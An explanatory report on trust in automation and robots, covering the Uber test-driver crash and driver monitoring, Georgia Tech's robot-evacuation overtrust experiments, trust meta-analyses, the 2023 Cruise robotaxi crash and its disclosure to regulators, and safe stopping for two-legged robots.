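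An attentive driver would have had at least two seconds to respond, so the case against Vasquez depends on whether her inattention was a choice. The NTSB's report calls her 26.5-second look down a clear example of deliberate distraction, but it also calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be true. Streaming a show against a rule she knew goes beyond letting her mind wander on a dull road, and is a fair reason to hold her responsible. But Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, so it could predict that some operator would be looking at a phone when the software failed. An operator who followed the rules might have saved Herzberg, but the arrangement would still have been unsafe for the next pedestrian. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal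 road safety regulator and the association of state motor vehicle administrators.

### Driver monitoring since the crash

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and fitted a driver-monitoring camera system that chimed when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor. Many ordinary cars now have some form of driver monitoring. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that every new car in the European Union must have a system that warns distracted drivers.

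Recent evidence on how well people supervise automated driving comes mainly from private cars with partial automation, which control steering and speed while the driver supervises. These drivers have no employer reviewing their videos, but their task is close to Vasquez's. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) followed three groups who drove Volvos with such a system for four weeks. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups, and one group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it. That is close to Vasquez's 34%, although the two studies measured different things.

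The same summary describes 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, according to the trade publication Electronics360. The IIHS concluded that drivers soon learn to work around such limits. A driver who responds to every warning may therefore have learned only how long they can look away before the next one.

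Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed how a driver-monitoring system can miss inattention. In both, a Ford using a hands-free system called BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The NTSB investigated the crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford's camera system gave a warning after a driver had looked away from the road continuously for five seconds, but a brief glance back reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second could therefore spend 90% of the time looking elsewhere without a warning. In San Antonio, the driver had repeatedly looked away, with only minimal glances at the road. In Philadelphia, where the driver was also drunk, the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone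 held in the same line of sight.

Ford's timer would have done little to help Herzberg in the final seconds, because Vasquez's last look down took about five seconds and the warning would have come at about the moment she looked up. The 26.5-second look would have set it off more than twenty minutes earlier, which might have changed her behaviour, especially if a supervisor had received a report. If a system had added up her glances, the total would have justified an alarm through much of the trip. The NTSB has now recommended that Ford's new cars detect accumulated short distractions.

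The Ford investigation also found a trade-off much like Uber's. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford was concerned about false alarms from signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this, so drivers were solely responsible for a hazard they had reason to think the car would handle.

These findings show that supervisors' attention slips and that a simple timer misses much of this inattention. They don't establish that attention alerts prevent crashes, whether the supervisor is a private driver or a paid test operator. In March 2026 the NTSB said federal research into whether monitoring eliminates distraction was still in progress, but it called for performance standards without waiting for the results. That call is reasonable because the standards would close obvious loopholes, but a camera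 can confirm only where drivers are looking, and they can look at the road without taking it in.

Another approach is to give the supervisor something to do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers accustomed to systems that let them share the steering were more inclined to take an active role in difficult situations than drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when the driver steers. Developers of driverless taxis have instead removed the person from the car, and remote staff help when the software sends a request.

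## The evacuation robot experiment and what shapes trust in robots

Rafaela Vasquez had supervised Uber's software for dozens of laps, but most people who meet a robot in a public place have to decide whether to rely on it after a few minutes at most. In the best-known experiment on that decision, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) staged a fire to find out whether people would follow a robot that had just led them the wrong way. Robinette, Li and colleagues reported the results in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016).

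### A staged fire

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's true purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. It performed well for some volunteers, but for others it went into the wrong room first and drove around in a circle twice.

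The volunteers then completed a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. A volunteer who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

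The main comparison involved 26 people. The robot had guided half of them well and half badly, and all 26 later followed it. The researchers had expected the people it guided badly to refuse. But that group had only 13 people, which is a small sample. If only 79% of people in general would follow a robot after such a performance, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in twenty.

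The other 16 volunteers took part in small exploratory studies of different failures. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, lists an "immobilized" robot (five people), "incorrect guidance" (six people) and a "broken" robot, which leaves five people for the last study. For several volunteers, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance study, the robot responded to the emergency by pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Most of the six people did not leave by the safe route they already knew.

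Robinette gave the totals to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016): 37 people followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main comparison followed, 11 of the 16 in the added studies did so too. (A later paper by the team counts 40 people who followed or stood by the robot, one more than Robinette's figures give.)

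In the main comparison the robot pointed to a real exit, so following it would have done no harm. The smoke was also in the hallway the volunteers had come through, which gave them some reason to try another way out. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, which shows that its recent mistake did not put them off but does not by itself show overtrust. The dark room was a better test of overtrust, but only six people took part in it.

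### Why people followed the robot

The researchers' main explanation was overtrust. Wagner said in Georgia Tech's press release that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do", and the team suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. The words on its side may have added to that trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the paper as finding participants "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" despite its mistakes. This fits Lee and See's distinction between purpose and performance, since a volunteer could reasonably think that a machine built for emergencies might be good at finding exits even if it was poor at finding meeting rooms.

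The paper also listed less dramatic explanations, according to the Monitor. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger. They may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to do so to complete the experiment.

There is some evidence that people followed the robot because they did not believe they were in danger. According to Wagner's slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, adds that several people dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and that others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. But people followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency seemed realistic, so disbelief cannot be the whole explanation. Believers and sceptics may still have followed for different reasons.

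Deference to the experimenters explains the results less well. Someone who only wanted to complete the experiment should have followed the robot anywhere. Yet the researchers found that people began to question its directions when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and three people left through the marked exit. People also go along with robots when they don't know that anyone is studying them. Wagner describes a study in which a robot waited outside a locked university dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time. Individuals did so about 80% of the time when the robot appeared to be delivering food, but only 3 of 16 did when it didn't, so they evidently took its apparent purpose into account. Holding a door takes little effort, though, and politeness could explain much of this behavior.

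The remaining possibility is that the volunteers hardly made a decision. Many of them did not notice the exit sign and concentrated almost entirely on the robot, according to Wagner's 2018 paper. Wagner suggests that stress may lead people to focus on the most obvious route, and that some participants may not have realised they had a choice. In a computer simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people had to choose between following a robot and following groups of people running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. This gives the explanation some support, because more people might have stayed with the robot if its authority were the main reason for following it. However, a running crowd is also some evidence of where the exit is, so following it can be sensible.

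Later experiments confirm that people readily follow robots out of buildings, but they do not settle why. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They ran 112 people through various conditions, and 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage fits 101 people out of 106, so the calculation evidently excludes a few. A companion paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), describes one of the conditions in detail. The robot led each person to a desk, and the researchers triggered the alarm four minutes later. Twelve of 14 people followed the robot out. It had made no mistakes on the way in, so they were not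 overtrusting a robot they had seen fail.

The Georgia Tech team's own simulations produced the most puzzling evidence. Before staging the fire, the team ran a similar scenario on a screen, with a robot that took a roundabout route to a meeting room and then offered to lead the way out of an emergency. In the simulation, poor guidance greatly reduced both how much people said they trusted the robot and how often they followed it. Real smoke and a real robot may keep people from thinking as carefully as they do at a keyboard. But the physical experiment also put an experimenter in the building and the robot within arm's reach, so the two experiments differed in several ways at once.

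Overall, the evidence suggests that people followed the robot more because their attention was narrow and they believed in its purpose than because they were simply obedient. Researchers could test this more sharply by pointing out the marked exit to half of the volunteers beforehand. If far fewer of those volunteers then followed a robot that had failed, inattention would have been the main problem, and better exit signs might partly fix it. If they followed anyway, the robot itself would have to give people a reason to doubt it.

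Even that test would not be fully realistic, because no ethics board will approve a real fire. Wagner warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers cannot assume laboratory results show how people will react in a real emergency. The same review mentions a simulated evacuation by another group in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. Nearly everyone followed the robot at Georgia Tech, so that result may depend on details such as being alone with the robot. The Georgia Tech team has since turned to virtual reality to create more threatening scenes, as *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains.

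### What makes people trust a robot

Outside emergencies, a robot's performance does affect how much people say they trust it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined 69 correlations between trust and other factors, drawn from ten papers. The average correlation *r* was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

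| Factor | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| The robot, all characteristics | 0.24 |
| The robot's performance (reliability, false alarms, failures) | 0.34 |
| The environment (the task, the team) | 0.11 |
| The person (ability, personality and so on) | 0.09 |

The confidence intervals for the person and the environment included zero, so the data did not establish that either factor mattered. Performance was most closely related to trust, but its correlation of 0.34 means it accounted for only about 12% of the variation (0.34 squared is about 0.12). Many of the differences in trust between people had other sources, including the imprecision of the questionnaires.

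Hancock and colleagues also analysed 11 experimental papers and found an average effect of *d* = 0.71, meaning that changing some factor shifted average trust by about seven-tenths of a standard deviation. This is conventionally a medium to large effect. They caution that these results rest on few studies and may change. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the three categories and found that several more factors significantly influence trust, including some human ones.

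These averages may not apply where people have something to lose. Lee and See's definition of trust, like most others, involves vulnerability, but *A Meta-Analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* points out that researchers often overlook it. A volunteer who rates a robot after a game with nothing at stake may be judging little more than its competence.

Two experiments with faulty robots show how much findings about trust can depend on the setting and the measure. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues invited people to a suburban house that the University of Hertfordshire had adapted for research, where a robot behaved either correctly or faultily. According to the summary in *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017), people who met the faultless robot rated it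 as more reliable, competent and trustworthy. But more than half of the participants complied when the robot asked them to do odd things, such as pouring orange juice over a plant.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the same question in a factory-like task. A two-armed robot called Baxter handed people the parts of a toy racing car and displayed instructions for building it against the clock. In the faulty versions, Baxter failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions, or did both. The researchers analysed data from 18 people and found no significant effect of the faults on how trustworthy, likeable or competent people thought the robot was.

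The study was too small to show that faults don't matter in factories. Eight people worked with a faulty robot and ten with a faultless one. With groups that small, an effect of the average size that Hancock and colleagues found would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The result for trust after the task was fairly close to significance. The test compares every person in one group with every person in the other and produces a number, *U*, which would be about 40 if the groups did not differ. A value of 17 or less would have been significant, and the result was 20.5.

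The design also blurred the difference between the two groups. Five people who worked with the faultless robot reported a fault. In the faulty versions, Baxter corrected its mistakes and displayed an apology, so those participants experienced a failure and a repair together. A third of the participants worked in robotics and may have expected a robot to make mistakes.

### Reported trust and actual reliance

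In Salem's house experiment, people rated the faulty robot lower but still carried out its strange requests. This gap between what people report and what they do appears in several other experiments.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to get through a virtual maze and to choose whether to use a robot as a guide. According to Wagner's 2018 summary of the team's maze experiments, participants in one version earned about two dollars, plus a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. After the robot guided them badly, they tended to report a loss of trust, but many chose it again in the second round. Some said a bad guide seemed better than none. In another version, the researchers told participants that their character would survive only if they got out in time. A single failure then reduced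 the number who followed the robot by 50%, roughly in line with their reported trust, compared with a 30% drop in the bonus version.

People became more cautious when a screen told them that a character might die, but the volunteers at Georgia Tech walked through real smoke behind a robot that had just gone in circles. Simulated danger can prompt careful deliberation that people may not manage in a physical emergency, so designers should not count on it there.

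Part of the gap between ratings and behaviour needs no special psychology. Trust comes in degrees, but following a robot is a yes-or-no choice. Wagner's slides illustrate this with a trust fall, in which one person leans back and hopes that another will catch them. Being caught is worth 12 points, being dropped is worth 0, and staying upright is worth 6. If *p* is the chance of being caught, leaning back is worth 12*p* on average. It beats staying upright when

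12*p* > 6, or *p* > 0.5.

Someone whose estimate of *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.6 has lost much of their trust and would probably say so in a questionnaire, but they should still lean back. If staying upright were worth only 3 points, leaning back would make sense for any *p* above 0.25. A person lost in a maze is in a similar position, because the alternative to following a guide they doubt is wandering alone.

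This example leaves out attitudes to risk, which Wagner's full model includes. The model also sets conditions for a choice to count as trust. The other party's actions must affect the result of trusting but not the result of the alternative. Compared with not trusting, the person must be better off if their trust is honoured and worse off if it is betrayed. They must also believe that the other party is likely enough to honour it. A volunteer who never noticed the marked exit had no second option in mind, so following the robot may not have been trust under this definition.

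Asking people afterwards does not reliably show whether they trusted a robot. In the staged fire, 81% of participants indicated that following the robot meant that they trusted it, which Wagner interprets as reasoning backwards from what they had just done. Behaviour and opinion differed more in the dormitory study, where 13 of the 15 participants who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat let it in anyway. A researcher who counted only open doors would have recorded those 13 as trusting the robot, but might have recorded none by asking only about bombs.

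For safety, whether people rely on a robot matters more than how they rate it, because a person who follows a robot into a dead end is in the same danger whether they distrust it or admire it. Ratings still help predict what people will do when a better alternative becomes available, since a customer who disliked the robot but had no other help may then abandon it.

### Apologies, promises and warnings

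If a robot's failure has cost it people's trust, its designers may want to win that trust back. The Georgia Tech team tested several ways of doing this in a virtual office, with more than 1,600 participants in all, according to Wagner's slides. The robot took a needlessly long route to a meeting room, and an emergency followed. The researchers varied the message the robot gave:

- An apology for taking so long.
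- A promise to be a better guide next time.
- An apology with an explanation that blamed the robot's camera, now fixed.
- An apology with an explanation that blamed the programmers for supplying the wrong map, now replaced.
- A statement that the robot's exit was closer, or that the other exit was blocked.

The timing of the message made a large difference. According to the slides, trust was about 23% when the message came straight after the mistake and about 70% when it came during the emergency, as people were choosing an exit. These percentages would fit groups of around thirty (7 of 31 and 23 of 33, for example). With groups of that size, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

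The team suspected that people forget quickly, so it shortened the survey between the mistake and the emergency. Trust after an early message rose to 33%, while trust after a late message fell to 58%. One would expect these changes if the shorter survey left the early apology and the original mistake fresher in people's minds. But differences of about ten points between groups of thirty could easily be due to chance, so this explanation is much less certain than the main effect of timing.

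Apologies and promises worked in these simulations, but messages with no content did not, nor did messages that people saw too briefly to take in. However, a promise to do better does not improve the robot's map, and people who follow the robot because of the promise are no safer than before. Repairing trust improves calibration only if the designers have also repaired the robot, or if people had lost more trust than the failure warranted. The explanation about the camera would justify renewed trust if it were true. So would the statement that the other exit is blocked, which people can sometimes also check by looking.

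Another approach is to lower trust when it is too high. The 2016 paper concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Robinette told R&D World that a robot would need to detect its own errors and detect when people expect something it cannot do. At Georgia Tech a person was steering the robot, so its "mistakes" were known in advance, but a robot that is really lost may have no reliable way to detect it.

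Even a fairly good warning can be hard to use. Suppose the parcel robot from the first section had a warning light for conditions outside its envelope. As before, 2% of its deliveries fall outside, and it succeeds on 60% of those and 95% of the rest. The light comes on in 80% of the deliveries outside the envelope and, by mistake, in 5% of those inside. The share of all deliveries with the light on is then

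0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065.

Only 0.016 out of 0.065, or about 25%, of the deliveries with the warning light on are really outside the robot's design conditions. The robot therefore succeeds on about 86% of deliveries with the light on, compared with about 95% with it off. A user who watches a few dozen deliveries may reasonably decide that the light means little. For at least half of the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6%.

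On the afternoon of the burst pipe, every delivery is outside the design conditions, so the light would come on for 80% of them and every warning would be correct. A user who had learned to ignore the light would miss these warnings when they were most useful. Showing how often the light has come on in the past hour could help, because a run of warnings is much stronger evidence than a single one.

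Researchers can also choose the wrong measure of success for such displays. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) separates physical safety from perceived safety, which concerns whether people feel threatened. It lists trust, comfort, familiarity, a sense of control, the context of use, and transparent and predictable behaviour as influences on perceived safety. In one study it cites, external displays on automated vehicles made pedestrians feel safer. That is worthwhile if the pedestrians had been needlessly afraid. But a display meant to calibrate trust should make people feel less safe when the vehicle is less able to cope, and researchers who measure only average comfort would count this as a failure.

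### Trust outside the laboratory

Field reports include cases of both too little reliance on robots and surprising attachment to them. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, an armed ground robot that the US military deployed to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely. A bomb disposal unit, by contrast, named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Neither account shows whether the soldiers judged their machines correctly. Refusing to stand near an armed robot that moves unexpectedly may reflect an appropriate level of trust.

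People can also form expectations of a robot before they have any record to judge it by. Wagner's slides mention a survey of parents whose children, aged nine on average, had movement disorders and might use a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body. Some 55% of the parents expected their child to climb, jump or run with the device. If it had been designed only for walking, many families would have been expecting from the start to use it outside its design conditions. These are questionnaire answers, however, and parents might be more careful once they saw the device in use.

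Passengers who fall asleep in driverless taxis are trusting the car with their lives, but the important decision was to get in. Unlike Vasquez, a passenger in the back seat has no steering wheel to take over, so staying awake would add little to the car's safety. People also sleep in taxis with human drivers. Whether getting in was overtrust depends on how safe the car is, which we can't judge from a passenger falling asleep. We also can't learn what the public thinks from these passengers, because people who distrust the cars mostly don't ride in them.

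Sleep matters more when something goes wrong and the car's fallback depends on the passenger. A sleeping passenger cannot answer a remote operator's question, ask the car to pull over before it enters a flooded street, or decide whether to get out when it has stopped in a lane of moving traffic.

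## When stopping is not safe: the 2023 Cruise crash and walking robots

The usual rule is that a robot should stop when something may be wrong. A stationary machine cannot run into anyone, and stopping gives people time to find the problem. This works well in factories, where an arm that freezes halfway through a weld rarely harms anybody. But the rule assumes that the robot can stay where it stops and that staying there is no more dangerous than moving. A robot balancing on two legs will fall if it simply stops, and a driverless car may be more dangerous stopped in a traffic lane than moving. Designers have therefore made such machines kneel or pull over before stopping, but these movements can also cause harm.

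On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had nobody inside. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

### Two collisions

At 9.29 that evening, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times and speeds below come from Exponent's annex and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the two parts of the investigation.

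| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| -7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| -5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| -4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| -2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| -0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| -0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
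| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Its software registers a fault and begins another stop | |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

When she landed, the robotaxi was about 6.5 metres from the place where it hit her. The Nissan's driver fled.

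It is disputed whether the robotaxi could have avoided the woman. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with the annex's calculation that the robotaxi could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was still 2.9 seconds and about 23 metres from the point of impact. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

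Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt. By a rough calculation from those figures, a driver who took three seconds to respond would have hit her without braking, but one who took two would have stopped about three metres short of her, so the conclusion does not hold for the quickest drivers.

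Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up by 8 mph earlier, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It did so because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that speeding up was inconsistent with California's rule on approaching pedestrians in a crosswalk and left less time to deal with surprises.

### Why the car moved again

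Cruise's software responded to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would make an emergency stop and remain there. After a side collision, which the software treated as less severe, the car would try to reach the edge of the road.

To locate the impact, the software used the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. But the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly determined that she had hit the side of the car, and so directed the car to pull over.

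Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. Its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Exponent calls the misjudged collision the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. Avoiding either error would apparently have kept the car still.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In the terms of the European rules described earlier, this was a failure of operational safety, because the parts worked but the design could not handle the situation.

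The car had other evidence that something was wrong. One camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, and a wheel began to slip. The mismatch in wheel rotation eventually put the car into a degraded state, the software's category for reduced ability to drive, which made it stop. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A check on the car's own condition ended the dragging, and the software still had not recognised that anyone was underneath.

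The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition does not necessarily have the lowest possible risk. Reducing the risk of another crash is of limited use when the greatest danger may be to someone the car has already hit.

San Francisco had criticised Cruise for robotaxis that stalled and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design that moved the car out of the way. But the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, while Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood", and another saw that the car was already pulling over.

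A five-second wait would therefore have given a person the chance to intervene, but that person might still have decided badly, since the remote team first classed the event as a "minor collision". Koopman also found no sign that Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did.

### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next morning. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, including those with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In a fourth meeting, the video played properly, and city officials noticed the car's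 second movement and asked about it.

The DMV disputes part of this account. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) states that the footage ended at the car's first stop and that the department learned of the rest from another agency. Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had tried to show the full video, but could not establish conclusively which version it played to the DMV. The firm did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's report omits GM's internal discussions.

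Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, one sent the day after the crash and the other ten days after it, and a bad connection cannot explain those omissions, although Cruise did send the agency the full video on the day of the first report. Quinn Emanuel found in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years.

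The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

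Koopman considers Cruise's poor disclosure arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations. But the California DMV's order also cites the car's behaviour, and its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe performance alongside misrepresentation. If Cruise had been candid, it might have kept more goodwill but still lost its permits until it fixed the software.

Cruise's chief executive had decided against grounding the fleet, calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. The crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That record is evidence of how often such collisions happen, but it provides little evidence of what the cars do afterwards. Like the parcel robot's 94.3% success rate, it is an average over conditions that rarely include the one that matters.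 A flaw in shared software can affect every car in the fleet, so the DMV had good reason to treat one crash as evidence about the other cars.

Cruise told NHTSA that a software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Koopman proposes a rule that would cover more than this known situation: after a collision, a car should not move at all until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it.

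### Cutting the power to a robot that balances

The robotaxi would have been stable if it had stayed where it was, but a two-legged robot needs constant small motor corrections to stay upright. An emergency stop, which protects people from other machines, can therefore make the robot fall on them.

Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged warehouse robot Digit, describes an emergency-stop button as a feature that immediately halts all robot movements. A robot that balances needs some of those movements to stay standing.

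A simple model shows how quickly a fall develops. Treat the robot as a weight on top of a stiff leg of length *l*, pivoting at the ankle. If it starts at rest with a small tilt *θ*₀ and nothing corrects it, the tilt after *t* seconds is roughly

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(*l*/*g*)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre leg, *τ* is about 0.32 seconds, and a tilt of one degree grows to more than 11 degrees in a second. If a stiff pole 1.7 metres tall topples over, its top hits the ground at about 7 m/s, or 16 mph. A robot with limp joints would crumple instead, landing closer to its feet and probably more slowly, but it could still injure someone beside it.

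Brakes that lock the joints might hold up a robot standing squarely on both feet, but they would not keep one in mid-stride from falling. In the same model, a robot moving forward at speed *v* can come to rest by placing its foot a distance *v*√(*l*/*g*) ahead of its centre of mass. At 1 m/s that is about 32 centimetres. So to stop walking, the robot has to take another step, and it needs clear, firm ground to step on.

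Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. A Category 0 stop cuts power immediately, a Category 1 stop cuts it only after the machine has come to rest, and a Category 2 stop leaves it on. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility added a Category 1 stop to Digit. Such a stop keeps a two-legged robot from falling only if the robot reaches a position it can hold without power before the power is cut.

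A controlled descent needs working motors, sensors and software, but people press an emergency stop when a robot is misbehaving, and its control software may have failed. Cutting the power works even then. A separate, simpler controller could manage the descent, much like the backup controller on the self-taxiing aircraft discussed later, though it would still need power and working legs.

Walking robots were known to fall long before they reached warehouses. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, a contest run by the US military's research agency, robots had to open doors, cross rubble and climb stairs without safety lines. Many fell, and their teams had to rescue them. Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP, which had tracks on its limbs, fell at a door and got up by itself. The winner, DRC-HUBO from the South Korean institute KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels, so it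 did not have to balance on two feet for every task. The organisers kept people away from the robots on the course, so a fall mainly endangered the robot. Being able to get up helps a robot finish its task, but does not protect a person it falls on.

### Kneeling robots and unfinished standards

Digit 5, the newest robot from Agility, unveiled in September 2026, can lower itself without anyone pressing a button. It monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The company's technology chief said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

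Kneeling makes sense mechanically because a kneeling robot has less far to fall and is more likely to hold its position without power. But the robot has to start early enough. Suppose it takes half a second to detect someone and two seconds to kneel. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume, covers four metres in that time. To finish kneeling while the person is still out of reach of a fall, a robot 1.7 metres tall would have to detect them nearly six metres away, which may not be possible at a blind corner.

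These timings are invented, and Digit 5 may be faster. The video shows that the robot can kneel for one approaching person, but not how reliably it detects people who are crouching or half hidden, or whether it can kneel safely while carrying a load of up to 50 pounds (23 kg).

A safety standard could require manufacturers to answer such questions. ISO 25785-1 is a planned international standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they have legs or wheels. According to Automation World, Agility proposed a new ISO standard for such machines, which it calls "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators". But Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that international safety standards specifically for humanoids were still in development in December 2026. Manufacturers therefore have no finished standard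 of this kind to test against. Even when ISO 25785-1 is ready, it will not cover robots in homes, because it is limited to industrial robots.

Meanwhile, the same article cites a projection that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without fences within about 18 months. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address standards, which lag behind the technology.

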